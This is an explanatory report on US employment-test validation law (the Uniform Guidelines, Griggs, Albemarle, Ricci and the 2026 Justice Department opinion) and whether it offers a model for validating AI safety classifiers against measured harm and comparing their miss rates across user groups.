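# Employment-Test Validation under the US Uniform Guidelines as a Precedent for AI Safety Classifiers

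## Employment tests, AI safety classifiers and the question of transfer

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US federal law against discrimination at work, issued the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) jointly with the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice. The guidelines set out when an employer has to show that a hiring test is related to the job. AI companies now screen messages with classifiers, which pick out those too dangerous for a chatbot to answer or a platform to show. The question is whether the employment standard could be a model for checking these classifiers.

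Under the Guidelines, a selection procedure is any measure that an employer uses as a basis for an employment decision, including written exams, physical requirements, probationary periods, casual interviews and unscored application forms. A procedure has adverse impact if its selection rate, the share of applicants selected, is substantially lower for one race, sex or ethnic group than for another. As a rule of thumb, the federal agencies look for a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. In an example from Raghavan and Kim's *Limitations of the Four-Fifths Rule* (2026), the selection rates are 67% for Black applicants and 90% for white applicants, a ratio of about 74%, which is below the four-fifths threshold.

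The Uniform Guidelines do not require a validity study from an employer whose selection process shows no adverse impact, though they encourage employers to use valid tests anyway. Where there is adverse impact, the agencies treat the use of the test as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it or a separate exception applies.

Validation means gathering evidence that a test score supports the employer's use of it. The Guidelines accept three kinds of evidence, and *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of each. Criterion-related validity means that test scores correlate with a criterion, which is an outcome on the job such as sales figures. Content validity means that the test samples the work itself, as a coding interview does for a programmer. Construct validity means that the test measures an underlying trait, such as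 leadership, and that the trait matters for the job.

These rules require that the documentation be kept and available, but they don't oblige an employer or a test vendor to publish anything. When Raghavan and colleagues searched the websites of 18 vendors of algorithmic hiring tests in April 2019, they found no information about validation for 13 of them.

The Guidelines' legal basis is uncertain. *When Machines Discriminate* (2026), a report by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, recounts that in April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to repeal their rules on disparate impact (liability for a neutral practice that falls more heavily on a protected group). In 2026, federal agencies are withdrawing the Guidelines too. Their design can still be worth copying for AI safety classifiers after they lose legal force.

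### What a safety classifier does

A safety classifier is a model, usually a small one, that sorts text, images or whole conversations into harmful and acceptable. A content classifier assesses the material itself, while a misuse classifier assesses what a user is trying to do with an AI system, such as getting help with a biological weapon. The distinction is less clear when the material is the user's own request.

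OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains how companies traditionally build these tools. Staff collect thousands of examples and label each one safe or unsafe under a written policy. The classifier learns to distinguish safe from unsafe using only the labeled examples, not the policy itself. OpenAI's newer gpt-oss-safeguard models take both the policy and the message as input and reason about how the policy applies. Both designs aim to identify breaches of the policy, not to predict whether those breaches lead to injuries.

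A typical classifier produces a score, and its operator picks the threshold that triggers a response. These responses vary widely. On Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, a classifier scans conversations for signs of suicidal thinking, and a flag brings up a banner with helplines, according to Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of users*. The company has been much stricter in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that it launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked and passed on to a less capable model.

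OpenAI also uses graduated responses. Its *GPT-5.6* safety documentation describes some classifiers that monitor an answer as the model generates it and can stop it midway. For businesses that build on GPT-5, OpenAI's *Safety checks* page describes a slower process. The company sorts requests by risk, sends an error and a warning email to an organisation that repeatedly makes high-risk requests, and cuts off access if they continue, usually after seven days. For the most serious cases, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* mentions trained human reviewers and a policy of notifying the police when a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk to others.

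Organizations other than AI developers also operate safety classifiers. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, a meeting on AI openness and safety, describes them as widespread in most chat applications. Anyone can download gpt-oss-safeguard and write a policy for it, and OpenAI tested it early on with Discord, the messaging platform. Operators also chain classifiers. OpenAI first runs small, fast ones tuned to miss very little, then has a slower reasoning model review the content they flag.

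### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose a classifier checks 1,000 conversations, and suppose that somebody knows for certain which of them are harmful. The numbers are invented.

| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags it | 80 hits | 90 false alarms | 170 |
| Classifier lets it pass | 20 misses | 810 correct passes | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

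The false-negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of harmful cases that the classifier misses, here 20 out of 100, or 20%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 90 out of 900, or 10%. Prevalence is the share of all cases that are harmful, here 100 out of 1,000, or 10%.

Prevalence strongly affects the share of flags that are wrong. In the table, slightly more than half are wrong. If both error rates stay the same but only one conversation in a thousand is harmful, the classifier raises about 125 false alarms for every harmful conversation it catches. For many kinds of harm, one in a thousand is more realistic than the prevalence in the table.

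Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. An operator should set it according to how serious each kind of error is. Anthropic accepted many false positives in biology because it judged that misuse there could be catastrophic, though it knew this would frustrate legitimate biologists. For its later Fable 5.1 model, Anthropic reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though the classifiers still block some harmless uses.

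An operator can read the row totals, 170 and 830, from its logs. The columns are harder to fill in, because someone has to establish which of the 830 passed conversations were harmful, and reviewers will have looked at few of them. Employers have the reverse problem. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) points out that an employer sees job performance mainly for the people it hired, so evidence about past employees does not automatically carry over to the applicants it used to turn away. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which the procedure being tested also determines which cases can be checked.

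### What "validated" can mean

A company that calls its classifier validated may have any of three things in mind, and they are not close substitutes.

Validating a safety classifier may mean checking that it agrees with human labels. In one of its tests, OpenAI counted gpt-oss-safeguard as correct only when its answers matched a "golden set" of labels under every policy at once. On two public datasets, the larger version of the model had F1 scores of 82.9% and 79.3%, according to OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of harmful cases caught. Such a score shows how closely the classifier applies a policy the way the labellers did, but its value depends on the quality of the policy, and policies differ. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of content moderators that pools seven public datasets, reports results for each dataset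 separately because each has its own policy and labels. The equivalent in hiring would be to check a test against recruiters' opinions of the applicants without looking at how those hired performed in the job.

It may also mean that testers tried to get past the classifier and failed. Anthropic states that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a trick that defeats a model's safeguards) for Fable 5.1. This is arguably the most important kind of evidence for biological weapons, where the main concern is a determined user. But a null result depends on how hard the testers tried, and it is a poor guide to how often the classifier misses a person in distress who is not trying to evade it.

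The remaining meaning is a demonstrated link to harm in the world. Measured harm is a recorded injury or loss, such as a hospital admission or stolen money, rather than a reviewer's view that a message was harmful. Such evidence most resembles criterion-related validity in hiring, but safety tests seldom come close to providing it. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks, which are standard test sets for models and their safeguards. They found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on simple proportions such as pass and fail rates, and that only 36 distinguish between levels of severity. They object that people read refusal rates as if they were outcomes, when halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm.

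Yu and colleagues suggest a partial fix: multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. On one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 84.8% of sexual ones. In a large collection of real chatbot conversations, self-harm made up about 0.05% of queries and sexual content about 5.9%. The formula gives roughly 1 unrefused query in 100,000 for self-harm and 9 in 1,000 for sexual content. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, which does not follow from its own inputs.) These exposures differ by a factor of about 800, although the refusal rates look fairly similar. The method improves on a bare pass rate, but it still measures only exposure, and nobody has yet shown that these exposures harmed anyone.

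In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) distinguish a measurement from the claim based on it, and argue that the wider the gap between the two, the stronger the evidence has to be. On that view, good agreement with labels is decent support for the claim that a classifier matches certain reviewers on a certain dataset, but weak support for the claim that it prevents harm. Their use of "criterion validity" may mislead readers who know the term from employment law. They define it as correlation with a known validated standard, and give another benchmark as an example of such a standard, whereas the Guidelines require the criterion to be an important element of job performance. A classifier could therefore have "criterion validity" in the AI sense without any evidence about harm.

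Hiring has this problem too. Performance ratings, as Mukundan and colleagues note, reflect supervision, task allocation and managers' judgment as well as how well someone works. An employer that validates a test against such ratings is therefore, to some extent, checking one opinion against another. The two fields seem to differ in degree, and perhaps by less than the contrast between "labels" and "outcomes" suggests.

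### The two proposals

Carried over to safety classifiers, the Guidelines suggest two requirements:

- (a) Operators must validate their classifiers against measured harm.
- (b) Operators must compare their classifiers' miss rates across user groups.

Both proposals follow the employment model less closely than they may appear to. In employment, a gap in selection rates between groups triggers the duty to validate. Proposal (a) has no such trigger and would apply even to a classifier that treated every group alike. Proposal (b) compares miss rates instead of selection rates. An employer can calculate selection rates without knowing which applicants would have done well, but calculating a miss rate requires knowing which cases were truly harmful. It is also unclear whose group should count, because a miss harms the user when the user is suicidal but harms other people when the user is planning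 an attack.

Academic work exists on each half. On (a), besides the review by Yu and colleagues, the closest proposal is the "Validity Case" of Mukundan and colleagues. It would require an institution that relies on an AI system's claim about a person to state the claim, supply evidence for it, and narrow or withdraw its use if the evidence fell short. Their worked examples are hiring, healthcare and legal assistance. They cite toxicity labels that vary with dialect as an example of bad measurement, but their proposal concerns services that shape people's rights and opportunities, and they do not develop it for safety classifiers. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) borrows more directly from the testing tradition. It covers how much AI increases a person's ability to do harm, which researchers often have to measure on a harmless stand-in task. The paper recommends a minimum correlation of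 0.25, a figure taken from behavioural science, between results on the stand-in and results on the real target. That target is also a test, so the stand-in is not checked against recorded injuries.

On (b), Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, recommend that every evaluation of a moderation system report the gap between the best-served and worst-served language communities as a headline result. They tested five open systems in eleven languages, and in 51 of the 55 combinations the system was worse than a native speaker at telling harmful messages from harmless look-alikes. They also found that if an evaluation reports only false positives, a language the system reads very badly can look the most fairly treated, which is a good reason to ask for miss rates. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports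 that chatbots' own safeguards also tend to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English, by an amount that varies with the type of harm.

No author appears to have proposed the Guidelines as a model for safety classifiers, so whether their approach transfers is an open question. Some writers come close. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI* mentions moderation models that disproportionately flag posts in Black vernacular English, but the legal cases it discusses concern jobs, housing and lending. *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (*Stanford Law Review Online*, 2026) argues that disparate impact law fits algorithms better than the humans it was written for, because an algorithm applies the same criteria to every input.

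Computer scientists have already taken one part of the Guidelines, the four-fifths rule, out of employment law, renamed it the "disparate impact" metric and built it into general-purpose fairness software. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) calls this "epistemic trespassing". The software kept the 80% figure but dropped the steps around it, including the choice of a comparison population, the tests of statistical significance and the employer's chance to justify the practice. The paper's objection to borrowing a number without its procedure applies to proposal (b) if only a fixed ratio is carried over, and much less to proposal (a), which tries to borrow the justification step itself.

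## What the Uniform Guidelines require of an employer

The Guidelines apply to most private employers with 15 or more employees, as well as to governments, unions and employment agencies, according to the EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification*, a set of questions and answers from 1979. The Guidelines cover discrimination by race, color, religion, sex and national origin, and leave age and disability to other laws. Many of the duties use the word "should", which the EEOC's text defines as what an employer has to do to comply, with some room for alternatives.

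Each of the four agencies adopted its own copy of the text, and they are withdrawing these copies one at a time. A Labor Department rule, OFCCP's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations*, ended the copy for federal contractors on October 26, 2026. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has removed references to the Guidelines from its own personnel rules. The EEOC's regulatory agenda includes a plan to rescind its copy, but the law firm Ogletree Deakins points out that an agenda entry doesn't change the law.

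Suppose that a company with 400 employees hires warehouse workers using an application form, a written test and an interview.

### Records and the "bottom line"

Under section 4, the company must first keep records of how its hiring affects men and women and five racial and ethnic groups: Black, American Indian, Asian, Hispanic and non-Hispanic white. The agencies accept several ways of collecting this data. For example, applicants can report their sex and race or ethnicity on a separate form, or the company can record what it observes when people apply in person. At least once a year, the company must check whether the hiring process for each job has an adverse impact on any group that makes up 2% or more of the local labor force, normally using the four-fifths rule.

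The company compares men with women and racial groups with each other, but it doesn't have to compare combinations such as Black women and white men. The agencies justify this in their questions and answers by saying that a neutral procedure with no impact on any race or sex is unlikely to affect a subgroup. That isn't always a safe assumption. If equal numbers apply from each subgroup, and a company hires 60% of white men and Black women but 40% of white women and Black men, every comparison the Guidelines require shows equal hiring rates.

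Employers with 100 or fewer employees have lighter duties. They keep yearly totals of applicants, hires, promotions and terminations, and they don't have to calculate adverse impact. The same applies to employers that don't have to file the EEO-1, an annual report on the makeup of their workforce. *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026) reports that the EEOC voted in July 2026 to propose ending the EEO-1. If the EEO-1 ends, the clause, read literally, would give every employer the lighter duties, which its drafters presumably didn't intend.

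Keeping no data on impact is risky for a company. If it also employs fewer people from some group than the labor market would suggest, the agencies may infer that its hiring has an adverse impact.

The agencies look first at the result of the whole hiring process, which they call the "bottom line". If a written test rejects a large share of Black applicants, but the company makes up for this at the interview and hires all groups at similar rates, the agencies usually will not examine the test, expect the company to validate it or take enforcement action over it. This does not apply to a test that keeps employees in jobs to which the employer once assigned them by race, or to requirements that courts or agencies have already found unrelated to similar jobs, such as a minimum height or a clean arrest record. Senior officials can also make exceptions in other unusual cases.

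The EEOC's *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* (1978), the notice that introduced the final text, describes objections to the bottom line from both employers and employees' representatives. Employers wanted a firm rule against enforcement whenever the overall numbers were even. Employees' representatives replied that the right to equal treatment belongs to individuals, so hiring some minority applicants can't excuse discrimination against others. The agencies didn't resolve the legal question and kept the bottom line only as a way to direct their limited resources toward the worst offenders. A rejected applicant can still file a charge about the test alone.

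### Three ways to respond to adverse impact

If the overall process has an adverse impact, the company checks each component to find the source. If the source is the written test, for example, section 3A treats the company's use of the test as discrimination unless the company acts.

An employer whose test has an adverse impact can drop the test, change it until the impact disappears, validate it and keep it, or justify it in some other way under federal law. The last option usually means showing that the business needs the test to operate safely and efficiently. The Guidelines provide little guidance on this option, and the agencies expect most employers that keep a test with adverse impact to validate it.

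An employer can drop or change the test without proving validity. Psychologists complained that an earlier draft encouraged invalid procedures as long as they had no adverse impact. The agencies responded by adding that any replacement should be lawful and "as job related as possible", but they kept the option. Validation under the Guidelines is therefore a defense for tests with adverse impact rather than a general standard of quality, and an employer can keep using an invalid test if it excludes every group at about the same rate.

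An employer that chooses validation must also look for alternatives. Under section 3B, if two procedures serve its needs and are about equally valid, it should use the one with less adverse impact. The questions and answers give an example in which a test selects Black applicants at half the rate of white applicants, while an equally valid alternative selects them at two-thirds of the white rate. The employer should switch to the alternative, even though its selection rate for Black applicants is still below four-fifths of the white rate.

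The agencies later explained what a reasonable search for alternatives involves. The employer begins with test manuals and journal articles, lists procedures that have proved valid for similar jobs, and checks whether any that are at least as valid as its own test would have less adverse impact. If its own test has low validity and high adverse impact, and it finds nothing better in the published literature, it may have to look for unpublished studies too. Asking the enforcement agencies is not enough. The employer can stop searching once the study is complete, but if a complainant or a civil rights group later presents a specific alternative with good evidence, the employer has to investigate it.

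The American Psychological Association supported careful thought about alternatives but warned that rigid enforcement would be expensive, particularly for smaller employers. The agencies kept the duty to investigate alternatives and clarified that it arises only when an employer has to conduct a validity study. The Guidelines include this investigation in their definition of "validated", so a study can show that a test predicts performance very well and still not meet the definition because the employer never considered alternatives.

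### Evidence from job performance

The agencies state no general preference among the three kinds of validity evidence, but criterion-related studies are the most familiar model.

Such a study starts with a review of the job to identify the duties or results that matter. The warehouse company might choose orders packed per hour, packing errors or absences. Under Section 14B, an employer can use such measures without a full job analysis if it can show that they are important in its workplace. It can also use supervisors' overall ratings if a study of the job shows that they are appropriate, or success in training if it connects the training to the job.

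Supervisors who know who did well on the test may rate those people higher, and the test will then appear to predict performance when it has only influenced the raters. The Guidelines require safeguards to keep test scores out of any judgment the study uses as a criterion. They also require employers to develop rating methods and instructions carefully, since the ratings may be biased against a group. A difference between groups on the criterion doesn't prove bias, according to the questions and answers, but the validation report has to describe the steps the employer took against bias.

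The people in the study should, as far as feasible, resemble the job's applicants, including in race and sex. An employer can test applicants and later measure the performance of those it hires (a predictive study), or it can test its current employees (a concurrent study). A concurrent study is quicker but riskier, because the company has already selected these employees and what they have learned on the job can raise their scores. If researchers apply a statistical correction for a narrow range of scores in the sample, the report must also include the uncorrected correlation.

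The Guidelines generally use the 0.05 level of statistical significance, which means that a relationship at least as strong as the one observed would occur no more than one time in twenty if the test had nothing to do with performance. They set no minimum correlation, so a very weak relationship can pass if the sample is large enough. With 50 people, the correlation has to reach about 0.28 (on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). With 1,000 people, about 0.06 is enough, although a test with that correlation accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in performance.

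Under the Uniform Guidelines, a statistically significant test is "subject to close review" if it has a low correlation, a large sample behind it and a large adverse impact. Sole reliance on a test that relates to only one of many duties is also subject to close review. An employer hiring a truck driver who will also handle customer accounts might be able to rely on a driving test alone, because driving is the major duty. The Guidelines set no numerical threshold for a "low" correlation, and the outcome of a close review must have depended a good deal on the reviewer. The advantage of this approach is flexibility, since a modest correlation may be useful for some jobs but not others.

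The Guidelines also have rules against overstating results. If a company tries 20 useless tests against a performance measure, it should expect about one to reach statistical significance by chance. Reporting only that test would be misleading. Results can also be overstated when a company combines several tests and chooses the weights that best fit one sample, because some of the fit will be accidental. The Guidelines recommend large samples and cross-validation, which means checking the result on people whose data were not used to produce it.

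A successful study supports only the kind of use it examined. If it shows that one passing score screens out probable failures, the employer can't use the study to justify a much higher passing score or to rank everyone who passed. Ranking usually excludes more people from the lower-scoring group, so it needs stronger evidence. Passing scores should normally reflect the proficiency the employer expects of its workforce.

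Some limits apply even to a well-validated test. An employer can't impose it on one racial group after exempting others, and it should give rejected applicants a reasonable chance to retake it. It generally shouldn't test people for a higher-level job unless most of those who stay will reach that job within a reasonable time, seldom more than five years. It also generally shouldn't reject people for lacking skills that new employees learn in a brief orientation, if doing so has an adverse impact.

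### Content and construct validity

An employer can show content validity with a job analysis and a test that matches it. This takes no performance data, so an employer can satisfy the Guidelines without checking whether high scorers do better work. Calling the Guidelines an outcome-based standard can therefore mislead.

Section 14C limits this route to things that an observer can see or that the employer can define in terms of the work. An employer can't use it for tests of intelligence, aptitude, personality, common sense, judgment, leadership or spatial ability, or for skills that new employees will learn on the job. A test of "dependability" doesn't qualify, but attendance in a previous job may, because it is observable. A written exam can be a fair sample of bookkeeping or editing, but one about acting under danger is generally too far from a firefighter's actual work.

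The American Psychological Association's division for industrial psychology thought that the draft guidelines neglected knowledge that a job requires but that an employer cannot test by having applicants do a sample of the work. The agencies partly agreed. The final text accepts a test of knowledge, skill or ability if the employer precisely defines that knowledge, skill or ability and shows that important parts of the job require it.

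Content validity also gives limited support for ranking applicants. In one of the agencies' examples, a warehouse job requires lifting 50 pounds, and nothing suggests that people who can lift more would do the job better. The employer can reject people who can't lift 50 pounds, but it can't rank the rest by strength. In a typing pool, though, typing is nearly the whole job and faster accurate typing produces more work, so ranking by speed is appropriate.

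Construct validity, which applies to tests of traits such as leadership, is harder to establish. Section 14D requires the employer to name and define the trait, identify the important work behavior that depends on it, and produce evidence that the test measures the trait and that the trait is linked to the work. At least one criterion-related study must support the link to work. The Guidelines warn that this is "an extensive and arduous effort" involving a series of studies.

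An exception applies if someone has done a suitable criterion-related study elsewhere and the result can properly carry over, but that evidence still rests on job performance. The agencies called their approach cautious because employers had little experience with construct validity in 1978, and they allowed for other methods as the profession developed. Under the Guidelines as written, though, an employer can't avoid a comparison with job performance by describing its test as a measure of some deeper quality.

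### The fairness study

A test can predict performance well overall and still underrate one group. Section 14B(8) therefore calls for a study of fairness. It defines a test as potentially unfair when members of one race, sex or ethnic group characteristically score lower than members of another, but the difference doesn't show up in job performance. The questions and answers give the example of two groups with average scores of 40 and 50 who do equally well at work. A passing score of 45 would probably exclude many capable people from the first group.

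A test can have a large adverse impact and still be fair in this sense if the lower-scoring group also performs correspondingly worse on a sound measure of the job. The four-fifths rule compares only selection rates, while the fairness study also covers what the scores imply about performance. Of all the clauses, this one is the most similar to an audit that compares errors across groups, although it doesn't require employers to calculate or equalize false-negative rates.

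An employer should generally investigate fairness when its test has an adverse impact on a group that makes up a significant part of the labor market, if a study is technically feasible. The need to investigate grows with the severity of the impact. If the study finds the test unfair, the employer can replace it, remove the items that cause the unfairness, or change how it uses the scores so that a person's chance of selection better matches their chance of success on the job.

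A fairness study is feasible only if the company has enough people from each group to produce statistically significant findings. The warehouse company may have plenty of workers but only eight from the group in question. The people studied should be doing comparable work and have similar experience if experience affects performance. Scores within each group also need a reasonable spread, because a narrow range can make a fair test look unfair. The agencies acknowledged that the duty to conduct these studies would fall mostly on test developers and on employers with many people in one type of job. Small employers that use their own tests generally don't have to conduct them.

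If a fairness study isn't feasible, an employer may keep using a test that otherwise meets the validity standards, unless the obstacle results from the employer's own discrimination. The employer has to do the study if it later becomes feasible. This seems a reasonable compromise, but it means the protection is weakest for small groups, where an employer is least likely to notice a problem on its own.

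Some psychologists and employers objected to the fairness requirement, telling the agencies that the profession had discredited the concept. The agencies conceded that there was serious debate but kept the requirement, citing the American Psychological Association's own testing standards and the Supreme Court. They also declined to impose a single definition of fairness in every case, so researchers could use other models if these suited the way the employer used the test. This avoided writing one definition into law while the science was unsettled, but it left employers unsure which analysis would satisfy an investigator.

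### When the evidence is incomplete

Many employers can't conduct a good criterion-related study. Under the Guidelines, a study is technically feasible only if there are enough people, a wide enough range of test scores and performance, and an unbiased and reliable way to measure performance. The Guidelines don't require an employer to hire anyone just to make a study possible.

Section 6B covers cases in which validation is impossible or unnecessary. An employer in this position still has to address adverse impact, even if it lacks the data for validation. If the test is scored, the employer should change it to eliminate the adverse impact or otherwise justify its use under federal law. If the procedure is informal, such as an unstructured interview, the employer can also replace it with a scored version and validate that.

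An employer with too few workers may still be able to validate a test by combining similar jobs into one study, using content validity if the test qualifies, or joining other employers in a cooperative study under section 8. The agencies encourage cooperative studies, and a participant needs no separate evidence unless something about its situation is likely to affect validity significantly.

Section 7 allows an employer to borrow a criterion-related study from another employer or a test publisher, on these conditions:

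- The study clearly shows that the test was valid where it was conducted.
- Job analyses show that workers in both places perform substantially the same major tasks.
- The study examines fairness for each group that is significant in the borrower's labor market. If it doesn't, and the borrower can't feasibly study fairness itself, it may use the test for the time being.
- No other difference between the two settings is likely to affect validity significantly.

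An employer remains responsible for any test it uses. If it buys one, it should make sure the publisher has the necessary evidence and will provide it if the agencies ask.

Section 5J permits interim use of a test that isn't yet fully validated. The employer must already have substantial evidence of validity and, where feasible, a study under way that should supply the rest within a reasonable time. The agencies say evidence is substantial if it raises a strong inference that full validity will soon be shown. A nearly complete study that lacks only its fairness results could qualify, but a plan to collect data someday would not. The employer has to record when the study began and when it expects to finish. If the test turns out to violate the Guidelines, the employer may still be liable for the interim use, including for back pay and legal fees.

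Validity evidence has no fixed expiry date. Under section 5K, an employer considers how it validated the test and whether the job or the labor market has changed. This flexibility makes sense because jobs change at different speeds, but it leaves the employer to judge when its own evidence is outdated, at least until somebody challenges it.

The Guidelines are much firmer about what doesn't count as evidence of validity. Section 9 rules out a test's reputation, its name, promotional literature, figures on how many employers use it, testimonials, and the credentials of sellers or consultants. Professional supervision may make validity more likely, but it can't replace documented proof. Even a federal official's assurance that a test is valid is not enough. Section 9 would probably need less adaptation than any other clause for use in another field.

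### How often employers complied

An agency sees a validation report only when it asks for one during an investigation or compliance review, and employers can't submit a study for approval in advance. The investigator first looks for adverse impact in the overall selection process, then in its components, and only then requests the validity evidence. The procedure therefore produces no count of employers that should have validated a test and didn't.

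Complaints are a poor measure of how many employers comply. The EEOC receives more than 88,000 a year from workers, according to Olson and Savage, but that figure covers all kinds of alleged discrimination. Many applicants also couldn't know that a test had an adverse impact or that the employer had never validated it. In the questions and answers, the agencies warn that validation studies begun "on the eve of litigation" had seldom proved adequate. Some employers evidently waited until a lawsuit was coming, but the agencies don't estimate how many.

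## Court decisions, the 2026 Justice Department opinion and the Guidelines' legal status

The Supreme Court found a duty to justify hiring tests in Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against discrimination at work, seven years before the agencies published the Guidelines. Withdrawing the Guidelines would not end that duty, because agencies can't withdraw a statute or a Supreme Court decision.

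### Court decisions from 1971 to 2009

*Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) concerned a North Carolina power company that required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test for all but its lowest-paid jobs. Both requirements excluded Black workers more often than white ones. The lower courts found that the company had not meant to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against it because neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and white employees who had never met them were doing the same jobs well enough. After *Griggs*, an employer needed a business reason for a test with a disparate impact, but the Court said little about how to prove one.

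*Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975) supplied some of the detail. A paper mill gave applicants two intelligence tests. Shortly before the trial, it hired an industrial psychologist, who spent half a day at the plant and designed a study for the mill's managers to carry out. Supervisors compared workers in pairs and picked the one who did the better job. The psychologist then checked whether those rankings matched the test scores in ten groups of jobs. The Court found four faults with the study:

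- The results were patchy. The two tests together, which is how the mill used them, correlated significantly with the rankings in only two of the ten groups.
- The supervisors had no clear standard, so nobody could tell what each of them meant by a better job.
- The study mostly covered jobs near the top of the promotion ladder, while the mill was testing people for entry-level work.
- The workers in the study were experienced and almost all white. The applicants were younger, mostly inexperienced and often not white.

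Vague ratings and unrepresentative samples can spoil a test of a safety classifier in the same way.

The Court judged the mill's study by the EEOC's 1970 testing guidelines, a forerunner of the 1978 text. Justice Blackmun, who agreed only with the outcome, worried that courts would apply those guidelines too rigidly and leave employers to choose between an impossibly expensive study and a quota. The Justice Department raised much the same objection in its 2026 opinion.

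In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Court considered the "bottom line", the agencies' practice of usually not challenging a test if the selection process as a whole showed no adverse impact. Connecticut used a written exam as the first hurdle for promotion to supervisor. About 54% of Black candidates passed, compared with about 80% of white candidates, so the Black pass rate was 68% of the white rate. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones. The Court held, five to four, that these totals were no defense to claims by Black employees who had failed the exam, because Title VII protects each person's opportunity and not only the group's share. The agencies could still use the bottom line to decide whom to investigate.

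By the late 1980s, the Court was making these cases harder for workers to win. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), four justices wrote that employers need not produce formal validation studies, even for standardized tests. *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) concerned an Alaskan salmon cannery where most cannery workers were nonwhite and most other employees were white. The Court held that workers had to identify the specific practice that caused a disparity. Under the ruling, the employer then only had to produce some evidence of a business justification, and the workers had to persuade the court that it failed.

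Congress reversed the holding about justification in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which also wrote disparate impact into the text of Title VII. A case now has three steps:

1. The worker proves that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. If nobody can separate the parts of a selection process, the whole process counts as one practice.
2. The employer proves that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
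3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve its needs with less impact.

The statute doesn't define "job related" or "business necessity", and it doesn't mention validation studies. A study is the standard way to prove the second step for a test, but the statute doesn't require one.

The last major case, *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), began with promotion exams that New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters in 2003. On the captain's exam, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of Black candidates and 37.5% of Hispanic candidates. The city feared a disparate-impact suit and threw out the results, and white and Hispanic firefighters sued. The Court ruled that discarding the results because of race was itself intentional discrimination unless the city had a "strong basis in evidence" for believing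 it would lose a disparate-impact case. The city had no such basis. The Black and Hispanic pass rates were well below four-fifths of the white rate, but that only gave workers grounds to start a case, and the evidence suggested that the exams were job-related. The company that designed the exams had been ready to supply detailed evidence of their validity, but the city didn't take up the offer.

*Ricci* warns against race-conscious decisions. It also suggests that validation can make such decisions less likely, since a city that had studied the evidence on its test's validity would have had a good reason to keep the test results.

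### Why guidelines are weaker than a statute

Congress never gave the EEOC the power to make binding rules about what counts as discrimination under Title VII. The agency can make procedural rules and require employers to keep records, but the validation standards are only its interpretation of the statute. An employer doesn't break the law merely by ignoring them, and it can defend its test in court with other evidence.

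For decades this mattered less than it might have, because the Supreme Court said in both *Griggs* and *Albemarle* that the EEOC's interpretation deserved "great deference". Courts now defer to agencies much less. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. In the 2026 dispute, the Justice Department cites this decision to argue that there is no basis for keeping the Guidelines if they aren't the best reading of Title VII, while the department's critics cite it to argue that its new reading can't override existing court decisions.

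### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

In February 2026, EEOC chair Andrea Lucas asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law requires, whether her agency's reading of Title VII was constitutional. The office's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), issued on June 9, concludes that the reading is unconstitutional.

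The office argues from the Constitution, which forbids the government to discriminate by race but allows neutral rules that happen to affect groups differently. Nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so if employers are liable for such effects regardless of intent, they have a strong reason to even out their numbers by race. The office concludes that the government may not pressure employers into discrimination that the Constitution forbids the government itself. Its main example is New Haven. The office concedes in a footnote that the city had no good evidence that it would have been liable, but says this only shows how strong the pressure is.

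The office proposes to save the disparate-impact provisions by reading them narrowly, so that a gap between groups matters only as evidence that an employer probably meant to discriminate. It takes this approach from *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court limited part of the Voting Rights Act to cases that raise a strong inference of intentional discrimination.

On this reading, an employer would only have to show that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. Selection procedures such as aptitude tests, background checks, SAT scores and high school graduation requirements would be presumed job-related, and only an arbitrary practice with no plausible connection to the job could lead to liability. The worker would have to prove that the practice itself, rather than outside factors, caused the disparity. The worker would also have to identify an alternative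 that is just as effective, taking cost into account. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness were reasonably debatable, the employer would win.

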